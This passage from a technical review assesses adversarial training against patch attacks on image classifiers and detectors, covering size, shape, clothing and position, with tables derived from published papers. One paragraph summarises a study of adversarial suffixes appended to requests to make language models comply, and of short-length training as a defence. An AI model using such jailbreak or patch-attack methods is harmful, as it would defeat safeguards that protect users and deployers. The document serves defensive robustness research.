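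Dai and colleagues warn that their bounds can be loose and that it is unclear whether expansion functions exist for neural networks. Their experiments are encouraging but involve no patches. They trained a CIFAR-10 network against faint noise. Adding a penalty on variation raised its accuracy against the worst of several noise, distortion and recolouring attacks from 2.5% to 12.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 72.9%.

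A follow-up drops the condition that one threat set must contain the other. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, compare any two attacks by how far each can move the network's raw class scores. If these distances are a and b for image i, then with high probability

$$L_1 - L_2 \le M \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (a_i + b_i) + D$$

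Here M limits how fast the loss can change with the scores, and D shrinks as the number of images n grows. The result applies to squares and eyeglass frames without changes. It assumes that the loss has a maximum. This is true for images because pixel values are limited, but the maximum may be too large to be very useful. The result is hard to use in practice because b has to be the largest shift that any frame can cause. A defender who could calculate this could already attack the network with frames and wouldn't need to predict the outcome from squares. The experiments cover 12 attack types, again without patches.

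*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proves a form of transfer across attack sizes for strings of text that an attacker appends to a request to make a language model comply. For a simplified linear model, the error bound depends on the ratio of the square root of the test length to the training length, so training on short strings helps against much longer ones. In tests on five real language models, training with strings of 20 tokens (short pieces of text) cut the success rate of strings of up to 120 tokens by at least 30%. The proof doesn't carry over to image patches, because it assumes a linear model and a limited change to each added item. A larger patch also covers more of the object, whereas an appended string hides nothing.

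Training on more kinds of attack is the obvious remedy, but it can increase error. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) analyses a simple task, introduced earlier by Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong clue to the label and many weak ones. Faint noise on every input can reverse all the weak clues, and a large change to a single input can reverse the strong one. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two attacks, can be better than chance. The conflict was milder in their experiments on real images, where training against several attacks usually added 5 to 10 points of error compared with training against each one alone.

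A patch resembles the large, concentrated change in this task, so the conflict could matter for PBCAT, which trains against patches and faint noise together. Squares and eyeglass frames both make large changes to a limited number of pixels, so the proof gives no reason to expect the same conflict between them.

Tramèr and Boneh also prove that, for linear classifiers, robustness to each of two kinds of bounded noise implies robustness to any blend of them. This doesn't guarantee robustness to two patches at once, because their blend weakens each attack in proportion to its share, while adding a second patch leaves the first at full strength. Suppose the correct class leads by 10 points in a linear classifier, and a patch on the left or on the right can each take away 6. Either patch alone leaves a lead of 4, but both together put the correct class 2 points behind.

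## Patches larger than those used in training

Robustness to the square used in training does not guarantee robustness to a larger patch, so only experiments can show whether any of it carries over. In a detailed 2019 experiment, Wu and colleagues trained face and road-sign networks on rectangles of a single size, then attacked them with squares covering 5% to 25% of the image.

### Faces

Wu and colleagues made a test patch by picking one of the ten people as the target and using 27 photographs of the other nine, three of each. They optimised a single square patch to make the network label all of these photographs as the target. They went through the photographs 20 times, pasting the patch at random positions and rotations. They then measured accuracy on validation photographs of the same nine people.

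The four patch-trained networks in the table were all trained on rectangles covering about 10% of the image, with 50 PGD steps. They differ in the rectangle's shape and in whether training used a search over every candidate position or only over a shortlist chosen by gradient. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Network | No patch | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.3 | 80.7 | 41.2 | 19.4 | 9.8 | 5.8 |
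| 100 by 50, every stop | 99.3 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 81.2 | 24.2 |
| 100 by 50, shortlist | 99.5 | 98.4 | 96.8 | 87.4 | 57.5 | 24.6 |
| 70 by 70, every stop | 99.4 | 98.4 | 97.3 | 96.5 | 63.2 | 44.1 |
| 70 by 70, shortlist | 98.8 | 97.5 | 96.3 | 93.8 | 92.2 | 31.3 |

The network trained on 100 by 50 rectangles with the full search lost almost no accuracy when the patch grew to 15% of the image. This is more impressive than it looks, because even the 10% square doesn't fit inside the training rectangle, so the patch's shape was new as well as its size. The network still classified four in five faces correctly at 20%, but fewer than one in four at 25%, although the side of the square had grown only from 100 to 112 pixels.

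Wu and colleagues concluded that their defence "remains highly robust" at a patch size of 20%. That is fair for two of the four networks, but the other two had fallen to 57.5% and 63.2%. The order of the networks also changes with patch size, so a test at the training size would not have shown which network to choose. At 10% the networks are within 1.6 points of each other, at 20% the best and worst are almost 35 points apart, and the best network at 20% isn't the best at 25%.

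The reason for the large spread at 20% is unclear. The full search did better than the shortlist with the oblong rectangle but much worse with the square, so neither the shape nor the search explains it. Wu and colleagues give one figure for each network and size, with no repeated runs, so some of the spread may come from chance in training or from the attack happening to find a better patch for one network than for another.

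At a patch size of 25%, training on patches had little advantage over training against faint whole-image noise. A network that Wu and colleagues had trained against such noise kept about 19% accuracy, only 5 percentage points less than the first patch-trained network.

### Road signs

The road-sign networks declined more gradually, even though the test patches were larger relative to the training patches. They had trained on rectangles covering just under 5% of the image, so a 25% patch has about five times the training area, compared with two and a half times for faces. The patch-trained network here used 7 by 7 squares, the gradient shortlist and 30 PGD steps.

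| Network | No patch | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.4 | 75.9 | 58.6 | 40.7 | 33.1 | 22.5 |
| Patch-trained | 94.7 | 90.7 | 88.4 | 81.8 | 72.3 | 58.7 |

The three other networks trained with 30 steps followed much the same course, with no sudden collapse at any patch size, and ended between 54% and 56%.

The attack on signs was weaker, so this result doesn't show that robustness carries over better on signs. Wu and colleagues optimised each sign patch on only 15 images and went through them 5 times instead of 20. With patches covering 25% of the image, the undefended sign network still classified 22.5% of images correctly, compared with 5.8% for the undefended face network. Sign images are also only 32 pixels wide, so the attacker can optimise just 768 numbers in a 25% patch, compared with 37,632 for a face image.

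### How much of the lost accuracy the training recovers

Raw accuracies are hard to compare across sizes, because a larger patch also does more damage to the undefended network. A simple correction is to ask what share of that damage the training undoes:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{trained} - \text{undefended}}{\text{clean} - \text{undefended}}$$

"Trained" and "undefended" are the two networks' accuracies under attack, and "clean" is the undefended network's accuracy without a patch. A share of 1 means that the trained network is as accurate under attack as the undefended one is on clean images, and 0 means that the training made no difference. Wu and colleagues don't calculate this share, but it can be calculated from their accuracies. For the first face network at 20%, for example, it is (81.2 − 9.8) / (99.3 − 9.8), or 0.80.

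| Network | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (100 by 50, every stop) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Road signs (7 by 7, shortlist) | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

The face network recovers as much at 15% of the area as at its training size, but loses most of this benefit by 25%. The sign network never recovers that much, though it still recovers nearly half of the loss at 25%.

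The low figure for signs at 5% is partly an artefact of the formula, which penalises this network for the 3.7 points of accuracy on clean images that it lost in training. The penalty lowers the figure most where the undefended network has lost the least accuracy. Any single figure is also unreliable, since the shares for the other face networks at 20% range from 0.53 to 0.92.

### What changed besides the size

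The test patches differed from the training patches in more than size. The training patches were image-specific, had no target label and were placed in harmful positions, whereas the size sweep used a universal patch with one target label and random positions. All three differences tend to weaken the attack. The 97.8% accuracy at the training size was therefore measured against a different attack from the one used in training, and accuracy might have collapsed at a smaller size with image-specific patches in well-chosen positions.

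A large patch placed at random is also more likely than a small one to cover the centre of the image, which in a cropped face photograph usually contains the most useful features. If square patches are upright, lie fully inside the image and are equally likely to land anywhere, they cover the centre about 21% of the time at 10% of the image area, 64% at 20% and 98% at 25% (half the image's width).

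This can't explain the whole collapse, because the larger patch was also more harmful when its position was equally bad. If every patch that missed the centre was harmless, the first face network must have been right on at least 71% of the images whose centre was covered to reach 81.2% overall at a patch size of 20%. At a patch size of 25%, the same calculation gives an accuracy of at most 25% on the images whose centre was covered.

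That could be due to the pattern or just to the extra area it hides. Wu and colleagues report no results for a neutral occluder of the same size, so their results don't show which. Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, included this control when they tested universal patches on an undefended YOLOv3 detector. They compared the number of objects detected with the adversarial patch in the image with the number detected with a plain white square of the same size in the same place. Patches smaller than 60 by 60 pixels, or 2% of the image, suppressed fewer than half of the objects that remained detectable with the white square. Patches of 100 by 100 pixels, or 5.8% of the image, suppressed more than 90% of them.

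On an undefended detector, a larger patch is more effective both because of its pattern and because it covers more of the image. However, the size comparison used only eight images and didn't include detectors trained against patches.

### Detectors tested at several sizes

Adversarial training has done much worse in size tests on object detectors. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) used it as a baseline for their own defence, which finds and removes patches. They trained the detector Faster R-CNN against patches made with 30 PGD steps, then attacked it with image-specific patches made with 200 steps and placed at random. They used everyday photographs from COCO and overhead images from xView. The scores are AP50 in percent, and the recovered shares are again calculated from the published scores.

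| Images and patch | Undefended | Patch-trained | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, no patch | 49.0 | 40.2 | – |
| COCO, 75 by 75 pixels | 19.8 | 23.5 | 0.13 |
| COCO, 100 by 100 | 14.4 | 18.6 | 0.12 |
| COCO, 125 by 125 | 9.9 | 13.9 | 0.10 |
| xView, no patch | 27.2 | 22.2 | – |
| xView, 50 by 50 | 8.4 | 12.1 | 0.20 |
| xView, 75 by 75 | 7.1 | 8.6 | 0.07 |
| xView, 100 by 100 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 0.09 |

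On COCO, training improved results by about 4 points at every patch size but lowered them by almost 9 points on images without a patch. Liu and colleagues don't state the size of the patches used in training, so readers can't tell which of the test patches were larger. The omission matters little here because the detector wasn't robust to patches of any size.

The training may have been too short. Liu and colleagues stopped after ten passes through COCO, which took about 13 days at 32 hours per pass on ten graphics processors. They accept that longer training or better settings might have helped. Their result is therefore weak evidence about what adversarial training can do for detectors, though the timings are a good guide to how much computing time it takes.

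*Adversarial Pixel Masking* (Chiang, Chan and Wu, 2021) also used adversarial training as a baseline, for a YOLOv3 person detector, but tested it only at the patch size used in training. At that size, the detector's AP fell from 77.8% against a 30-step attack, the strength used in training, to 48.6% against a 100-step attack. Testing such a detector across patch sizes would mean little unless the attack ran long enough at every size.

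One paper varied the patch size when testing its own defence, a network that learns to blank out patches before the image reaches the detector. The network was trained on square patches as wide as 80% of the shorter side of the person's box. With this defence, the detector's average precision was 88.6% at the training size, 82.3% when the patches were 12.5% larger, and 82.5% when they were 50% smaller.

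The drop for smaller patches is odd, since a smaller patch in the same place fits inside the area the training patch covered. The detector may have learned to treat a patch as a sign of a person, as Chiang, Chan and Wu suspected. Every person in the training images carried a patch, and the adversarially trained detector scored higher on people with patches of random noise (95.4%) than on people without patches (88.9%). Chiang, Chan and Wu argue that blanking out the patch removes this clue, but their masking defence also scored higher with noise patches (92.2%) than without patches (87.8%). If the patch's size is part of the clue, a larger or smaller patch could lower the score.

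### Size sweeps from 2025

Some newer work varies the patch size on other kinds of model. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested Feature Norm Clip, a defence that limits how strongly any part of the image can activate the detector's internal features. They started with a patch whose side was 20% of the diagonal of the box around the person and enlarged it in steps to 1.5 times that width, or 2.25 times the area.

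At the original size, the defended detector's AP was at least 53%, compared with 37.3% for the undefended one. At the largest size, an adaptive attack left no significant difference between the two detectors. Patches optimised on the undefended detector and enlarged by the same amount left the defended detector's AP above 60%, so the extra occlusion alone did little harm, and the defence failed because the adaptive patch was both large and optimised against it.

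Zhang and colleagues also removed a confound in Wu and colleagues' sweep, where larger patches gave the attacker more pixel values to optimise. They optimised every patch at 300 by 300 pixels and changed only how large it appeared in the image. The attack was still stronger when the patch appeared larger.

They knew of no earlier study that had measured the effect of larger patches on defended models, although Wu and colleagues had done so for classifiers six years earlier. Their own size sweep doesn't show how larger patches affect patch-trained models, because Feature Norm Clip involves no training against patches. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) has a similar limit, because it varies patch size on a ResNet-18 classifier but uses its adversarially trained ResNet-50 to compare patch positions.

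### Training on larger patches

The obvious remedy is to train on patches as large as the ones an attacker might use. Li and colleagues tried something close to this in 2025 with PBCAT, their training method for detectors. They enlarged the square from which the training patch is cut, and kept half of its 16 pieces each time. They tested each version against the same three attacks, which were a digital patch worn by a person and two sets of patterned clothes that cover most of the body. The scores are AP50 in percent.

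| Side of the training square, as a share of the box's diagonal | Area of the pieces kept, in a square box | Worn patch | Clothes with a repeating pattern | Clothes with a camouflage pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 8% | 78.3 | 50.8 | 46.2 |
| 42% | 18% | 80.4 | 49.1 | 38.5 |
| 57% | 32% | 63.4 | 24.6 | 43.6 |

The middle setting helped slightly against the worn patch, but the largest setting scored 17 points lower than the middle one. Neither enlargement improved the results against clothing attacks, which large training patches should have helped with most.

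Li and colleagues guess that the detector has too little capacity to learn from such large patches. They also suspect that the patches destroy too much of the object, but this doesn't fit the experiment very well, because nothing suggests that Li and colleagues lifted PBCAT's limit on pixel changes for the larger squares. The patch's area doesn't predict the outcome. In another comparison, they left the square at its usual size, cut it into 64 pieces and kept 70% of them instead of half. This raises the patch's area only from 8% to 11% of a square box, but AP50 against the worn patch fell from 77.6% to 63.0%. A detector trained on patches covering 11% of the box did no better than one trained on 32%, while one trained on 18% did much better than both.

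A person's shape may be another cause. In a box three times as tall as it is wide, the 28% square is slightly narrower than the box, the 42% square is a third wider, and the 57% square is almost 80% wider. Unless training crops the patch to the box, much of the largest patch lies on the background. If the worn test patch follows the usual settings that Zhang and colleagues describe, its side is only 20% of the diagonal, so enlarging the training square also moved it further from the size of the test patch.

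Adding faint noise to the whole image worked far better than enlarging the patch. A detector trained only on square patches had an AP50 of 35.4% against the worn patch, slightly below the 37.3% of an undefended detector. Adding the noise raised the trained detector's AP50 to 72.8%.

These results don't show whether the face networks failed at 25% because their training patches were too small. Finding out would require training a network on 25% patches and testing it at the same size. If that network also failed, the problem would be the difficulty of large patches rather than a failure to carry over. Results from certified defences suggest that large patches are hard regardless. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) describes a defence for classifiers that give an image several labels. Its certified AP falls almost to zero for patches covering 32% of the image, even though its masks are set for the patch size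 that the defender expects.

Training might also work better with large patches if patch size increased gradually during training. Wu and colleagues saw a similar effect with whole-image noise. Training made no progress when they started with changes of up to 16 brightness levels. When they started at 4 levels and doubled the limit in stages, the face network trained successfully at 16 and kept 90.6% accuracy on clean images. Neither they nor Li and colleagues tried gradually increasing patch size.

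## Eyeglass frames, stickers and patterned clothing

The test patches in the size sweep were all squares, similar in outline to the training rectangles. Wu and colleagues also tested their rectangle-trained networks on two attacks with quite different outlines: adversarial eyeglass frames and several small stickers on a stop sign.

### Frames and stop signs

The 2016 eyeglass attack optimises the colours of eyeglass frames so that a face-recognition network misidentifies the wearer. The frames cover only 6.5% of the image, but they don't fit inside the training square. Training on rectangles still helped a great deal. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a later evaluation of face-recognition systems, put the improvement at 80%. Oblong and square training patches worked about equally well.

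The frames differed from the training patches more in shape than in position, because the search for harmful positions had probably put patches over the eyes in many of the training faces.

The road-sign test used 40 stop signs, and the attack optimised the stickers for 1,000 steps. The undefended network recognised 10 of the 40 signs, or 25%. The best rectangle-trained network recognised 90.5%, or about 36 signs, which is presumably an average over several runs because 90.5% of 40 isn't a whole number. It was trained on 7 by 7 squares, with a search over every candidate position and 30 PGD steps. The same training with 10 by 5 rectangles gave 82.5%, or 33 signs. A gap of about three signs could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that the rectangle's proportions matter more for road signs than for faces.

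Both tests were digital and used fixed masks, so the attacker could recolour the frames or stickers but not move or reshape them.

A simple follow-up would be to repeat the eyeglass test on a network trained with a different patch shape. Wu and colleagues released such a face network, trained on circles 80 pixels in diameter. The circles cover 10% of the image, almost the same area as their 70 by 70 squares. They published no results with the release.

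### The same defence on other face networks

Tong and colleagues applied the rectangle training to five face-recognition networks and attacked each in three ways. Two of them also co-wrote the original paper, so this isn't a fully independent check, but the results are much less favorable. The networks had to tell 100 people apart instead of ten, and the test set had one photograph of each person.

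The first attack used eyeglass frames again. The second put rectangular stickers on the forehead and both cheeks, which together covered about 20% of the image. The third used a cloth face mask printed with a grid of colours. Coarse fabric can't hold fine detail, so the attacker could choose only the colours of 128 cells, arranged 8 by 16. Before the attack bends it to fit the face, the grid measures 80 by 160 pixels, about a quarter of the area of a 224 by 224 image.

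Without the defence, an attacker with full knowledge of the network succeeded at least 94% of the time with each of the three. After rectangle training, the results depended on both the attack and the network:

- VGGFace, the type of network that the defence was designed for, was right on more than 70% of the photographs with frames or stickers, but the face masks still defeated it.
- Face masks fooled four of the five networks more than 70% of the time.
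- The exception was FaceNet. Its error rate against face masks fell from 100% to 24%, but the training helped it considerably less against frames and stickers.

Tong and colleagues conclude that robustness to one type of perturbation doesn't generalise to others. But VGGFace mostly withstood the stickers, which were a fairly demanding test. Each attack used three stickers, which covered about twice the area of the rectangles in the original recipe, although they avoided the eyes.

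Face masks differ from the training rectangles in size, outline and texture, and any of these could explain why the masks work so well. The number of values the attacker can choose doesn't explain it, because a mask has only 384 (three for each of its 128 cells), while stickers covering 20% of the image have about 30,000.

Covering the lower face probably makes recognition somewhat worse whatever the pattern. Tong and colleagues didn't test a plain mask, but they tested patterns optimised on other networks, which are a rough substitute. When the attacker knew nothing about the target network, face masks fooled the undefended networks 26% to 30% of the time, compared with 3% to 23% for frames and at most 5% for stickers. Masks optimised on the target itself fooled four of the defended networks more than 70% of the time. The pattern must therefore account for much of the failure, unless rectangle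 training made the networks worse at recognising people in masks.

FaceNet's results are hard to explain simply. It was most robust to the largest of the three patches, which was also the least like a small rectangle of noise. The type of network evidently matters, and Wu and colleagues had tested only one type on faces.

A separate group, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), reports the worst results. Their paper, *Embodied Active Defense*, used rectangle training as a baseline for a defence that moves the camera to get a better view. The network had to decide whether two images showed the same person. The test patches covered 8% of the image, and the paper's illustrations show adversarial glasses. Attacks that tried to hide a person's identity succeeded 67% to 96% of the time after rectangle training, compared with 98% to 100% without it. The training made hardly any difference when the attacker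 tried to pass as a particular other person. It also lowered accuracy on clean images from 88.9% to 79.6%.

This is a poor test of the original recipe because the training attack was weak. Wu, Yang and colleagues used 10 PGD steps of 2 brightness levels each, which can move a pixel at most 20 levels from its starting value, compared with up to 127.5 in the original recipe. A network trained this way may fail against glasses because its training patches were barely adversarial, rather than because the glasses have a new shape.

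### Attacks that choose the outline

The attacker can't change the outline of frames, stickers or face masks. *Shape Matters* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) let the attacker optimise the outline together with the pattern.

Their patch starts as a circle. They represent it as a polygon with a centre O and a corner at the end of each of a set of evenly spaced rays, so that lengthening a ray pushes one corner outwards. To improve the ray lengths by following the gradient, they need a mask that changes smoothly as the corners move, which a mask of zeros and ones doesn't do. For each pixel C, they find the point D where the line from O through C meets the outline, and set

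$$m(C) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \tanh\!\left(100\left(1 - \frac{|OC|}{|OD|}\right)\right)\right]$$

A pixel nine-tenths of the way to the outline gets a value of almost exactly 1, and a pixel a tenth of the way beyond it gets almost exactly 0, so only pixels very close to the outline get values in between. Each step of the attack updates both the pattern and the ray lengths, with a penalty if the patch grows beyond the permitted area. After 70% of the steps, the attack rounds the mask to zeros and ones and then adjusts only the pattern.

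Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of shape by making the patches plain white and optimising only their outline. They tested an undefended ResNet-152, an image classifier, on ImageNet photographs that it had classified correctly. White squares covering 3% of the image fooled it on 1.3% of the photographs, and white circles of the same area on 3.3%. White patches with an optimised outline fooled it on 23.6%, although they covered only 2.4% of the image on average. Filling in the dents in these outlines more than doubled the patches' area but reduced the share of photographs that fooled the network to 5.0%.

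When an attacker chooses the outline of a plain white patch, the patch does more than hide part of the image. It covers much the same area as before, and the added harm comes from the position of its edges. A network could tolerate hidden regions well and still be vulnerable to a patch shaped this way.

The outline matters less when the attacker can also choose the colours. With patches covering about 0.5% of the image, optimising the outline raised the attack success rate on ResNet-152 from 44.3% for squares to 52.2%. At 3%, the rates were 96.5% and 97.9%.

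Chen and colleagues did not test any network trained against patches, because they considered such training too inefficient for ImageNet. The closest they tested was a ResNet-152 trained against faint whole-image noise. Its error rate was 36.8% without a patch, 61.0% with square patches covering about 0.5% of the image, and 62.5% with patches whose outlines were optimised. Optimising the outline therefore raised the error rate by 1.5 points, compared with 8 points on the undefended network. Perhaps adversarial training of any kind makes a network less sensitive to odd outlines, but one comparison involving noise training is weak evidence for the effect of training against rectangular patches.

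The basic version of the method can't produce shapes with holes, such as eyeglass frames, because each ray crosses the outline only once. A more complex version lets the outline cross each ray several times, but it never raised the success rate by more than 3.5 points.

An irregular outline doesn't by itself make a patch more effective; it has to be optimised for the attack. *BadPatch* (2024), which makes natural-looking patches with an image generator, found that square patches attacked more effectively than irregular ones. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) optimises the shapes of several patches at once to fool near-infrared face recognition. It draws smooth curves through movable points and improves them by trial and error, without access to the network's gradients. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking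 Infrared Object Detection* (2026) criticises earlier shape attacks for a trade-off between the range of shapes they can draw and how effectively they can optimise them.

None of the tests described above on rectangle-trained networks let the attacker design the patch's outline. Good results against eyeglass frames are therefore weak evidence that these networks would withstand an outline designed to defeat them.

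### Clothing that covers most of a person

Adversarial clothing changes the patch's shape far more than frames or stickers do. Li and colleagues tested PBCAT against two kinds of clothing, one with a pattern that repeats so that it works from many angles and one that resembles ordinary camouflage. They rendered a three-dimensional figure in each outfit and placed it in front of 130 background images. They also tested a digital patch placed on people in ordinary photographs. In all three attacks, the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

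PBCAT combines faint whole-image noise with a patch made of the most sensitive pieces of a square. Li and colleagues also trained detectors using versions of the method with parts left out. The scores below are AP50 percentages for Faster R-CNN.

| Training | Worn patch | Repeating pattern | Camouflage pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None against attacks | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
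| Whole-image noise only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches and noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Randomly chosen pieces and noise | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| Pieces chosen by gradient and noise (full PBCAT) | 77.6 | 60.2 or 63.3 | 56.4 |

The paper gives the full method's score against the repeating pattern as 60.2 in the main comparison but 63.3 in the component tests. The discrepancy doesn't affect any conclusion, but it suggests that gaps of a few points mean little.

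Adding square patches to noise training improved the score against the worn patch by almost 17 points, but lowered the scores against clothing by 6 and 20 points. Training on squares seems to have specialised the detector in resisting patches, leaving it weaker against attacks that look different. The comparison is imperfect because the noise-only detector came from earlier work by some of the same researchers, although PBCAT largely follows its training settings.

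PBCAT's large gains came from using the gradient to pick the pieces of the patch, which concentrates the training on the parts of the object where the detector is weakest. When the pieces were chosen at random, the detector did worse than with whole squares against both the worn patch and the repeating pattern. The random pieces also varied the patch's outline, so neither cutting up the patch nor varying its outline explains the gains.

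Using 16 large pieces instead of 64 lowered the scores against both outfits by about 10 points. When every pixel counted as its own piece, the score against camouflage rose slightly to 59.4%, but the score against the repeating pattern fell sharply to 20.4%. Robustness to one kind of clothing therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to the other, even though both cover much the same part of the body.

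These comparisons weaken the claim that the clothing attacks were "unseen". PBCAT's training didn't include clothing, but Li and colleagues compared settings by their scores against the same three attacks. Keeping 30% or 70% of the pieces instead of half gave worse results against all three. If they chose the settings based on these scores, the method is partly tuned to the test attacks, and a fourth attack would be a fairer test.

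### Outline or coverage

Training on rectangles helped a lot against eyeglass frames and stop-sign stickers, while training on squares alone did almost nothing against clothing. One likely reason is that clothing alters much more of the object. Eyeglass frames have an unusual outline, but they leave the mouth, nose and jaw visible to a model that has learned to rely on unaltered parts. Clothing replaces the texture of most of the body, which leaves such a model little more than the head, hands and silhouette. If this explanation is right, a new outline does little harm as long as the patch is small and leaves enough useful detail in view.

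However, the scores for squares alone can't establish this. That detector did no better than an undefended one even against a worn patch, so it had no robustness to carry over to clothing, whereas the original classifiers were robust to their training shape.

The detector trained on squares and noise is a better test, since it did resist the worn patch. The recovered share from the size comparisons, which is the part of the undefended detector's loss that training undoes, helps to allow for the greater strength of the clothing attacks. Calculated from the published scores, with the undefended detector's 96.2% on clean photographs and 86.4% on clean rendered scenes, the shares are:

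| Training | Worn patch | Repeating pattern | Camouflage pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image noise only | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Square patches and noise | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Full PBCAT | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

When the attack changed from a patch to clothing, the benefit more than halved with squares and noise but stayed about the same with the full method. (The table uses the lower of the two scores for the repeating pattern.) A training method that includes small patches can therefore work against attacks that cover a large area, at least for Faster R-CNN. The noise probably helps because it is the only part of the training attack that reaches the whole body.

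Results are less consistent for two other detectors, the single-stage FCOS and the transformer-based DN-DETR. The table gives AP50 in percent and adds a test with small square patches on every object in everyday photographs.

| Detector and training | Small squares | Worn patch | Repeating pattern | Camouflage pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS, none against attacks | 17.6 | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
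| FCOS, noise only | 26.7 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS, PBCAT | 27.8 | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR, none against attacks | 7.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR, noise only | 32.0 | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR, PBCAT | 32.7 | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

PBCAT has the best score in every column, but some of the gains are small. Against the worn patch, it was only 4 points better than no defence on FCOS. Against the small squares, the attack most like its training patches, it was only about 1 point better than noise alone on both detectors.

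FCOS performed fairly well against the repeating pattern and badly against camouflage, while DN-DETR did the reverse. Li and colleagues trained both with a smaller patch and a tighter pixel limit than they used for Faster R-CNN, which may explain some of the difference from the earlier results. These settings can't explain the difference between FCOS and DN-DETR, because both were trained with the same patch settings and tested on the same kinds of clothing.

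## New positions, several patches and patches beside the object

The eyeglass frames and stickers had fixed places on the face or the sign, but an attacker with an ordinary square patch can also choose where to put it. In 2020, Rao and colleagues measured how much this choice matters by training networks on patches in different positions and then attacking every network in the same ways.

### Training at one position

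The table gives robust test error in percent on CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs. Fixed patches sit near the top left corner, and random patches can sit anywhere in the border around the protected centre. Searched patches start at a random position and then move to raise the loss. Each error figure is based on the worst result for each image over 33 restarts.

| Training patches | CIFAR-10, fixed | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, searched | Signs, fixed | Signs, random | Signs, searched |
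|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 12.5 | 95.4 | 98.8 |
| Random-valued occluders | 94.5 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 6.7 | 69.2 | 79.9 |
| Fixed position | 63.4 | 82.1 | 85.1 | 3.0 | 85.6 | 93.9 |
| Random positions | 51.0 | 60.9 | 63.3 | 3.4 | 11.3 | 16.4 |
| Search, one direction per step | 40.4 | 54.2 | 62.8 | 3.1 | 7.6 | 10.4 |
| Search, four directions per step | 27.9 | 39.6 | 45.1 | 3.3 | 7.4 | 10.6 |

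On traffic signs, training at one position gave almost no protection elsewhere. The network's error was 3.0% at the position used in training and 85.6% at random positions. A network trained on random-valued occluders, without any adversarial patterns, had a lower error of 69.2% at random positions. The recovered share fell from 0.97 at the fixed position to 0.11 at random ones. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

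The traffic-sign figures make a typical new position look worse than it is. The fixed corner was easy to defend, since even the undefended network had an error of only 12.5% there, presumably because the corner of a sign photograph shows mostly background. The random-position attack also tries a new position with every restart, whereas the fixed-position attack changes only the starting pattern. The 85.6% is therefore the error when an attacker can try 33 positions on each image and keep the best. Extra tries made a large difference on CIFAR-10, where going from 3 to 30 restarts of 100 steps raised the error of the fixed-position network from 43.3% to 71.2%.

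On CIFAR-10, the network trained at the fixed position wasn't the most robust one even at that position. Its error there was 63.4%, compared with 51.0% for the network trained at random positions and 27.9% for the one trained with the full search. Against a shorter attack, with 50 steps and three restarts, the fixed-position and random-position networks had about the same error there (12.7% and 13.2%). A network trained with patches always in one corner may learn to make short attacks fail, for instance by making the gradient there uninformative, instead of learning to ignore the corner. This is only a guess, since Rao and colleagues didn't investigate it.

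### Better positions or better patterns

Searching for a position at test time raised the error of the random-position network on CIFAR-10 only from 60.9% to 63.3%, probably because 33 random restarts already try many positions. With just three restarts of 50 steps, the search raised the error from 16.8% to 25.7%.

Training with the full search lowered the error under the strongest attack from 63.3% to 45.1%, but it also required the most computation of the training methods. The table also includes the networks that Rao and colleagues trained with an equal amount of computation, 50 forward passes. All errors in the table are for the searching attack.

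| Training positions | PGD steps | Forward passes | CIFAR-10 | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25 | 25 | 63.3 | 16.4 |
| Random | 50 | 50 | 35.7 | 20.0 |
| Search, one direction | 25 | 50 | 62.8 | 10.4 |
| Search, four directions | 10 | 50 | 56.5 | 23.2 |
| Search, four directions | 25 | 125 | 45.1 | 10.6 |

On CIFAR-10, random positions with 50 steps gave the lowest error, with less than half the computation of the full search. On traffic signs, the extra steps didn't help, and the search with one direction per step worked best among the methods that used 50 passes. Rao and colleagues trained only one network per recipe, so gaps of a few points may be chance, but the drop from 63.3% to 35.7% is hard to dismiss as chance.

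The results on undefended networks may explain why the two datasets differ. On CIFAR-10, a patch in the fixed corner defeated the undefended network on almost every image, so nearly any position works and the pattern matters more. On traffic signs, a patch in the same corner was mostly harmless, so training benefits from finding the positions where a patch does harm.

Li and Ji (2021), in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, trained a generator network to produce both a patch pattern and a position for each image in a single pass. On an undefended face network, patches covering 1% of the image succeeded 46.3% of the time at learned positions and 35.4% at random ones. At 10% of the image, the rates were 99.5% and 96.5%, so position mattered more for the smaller patch.

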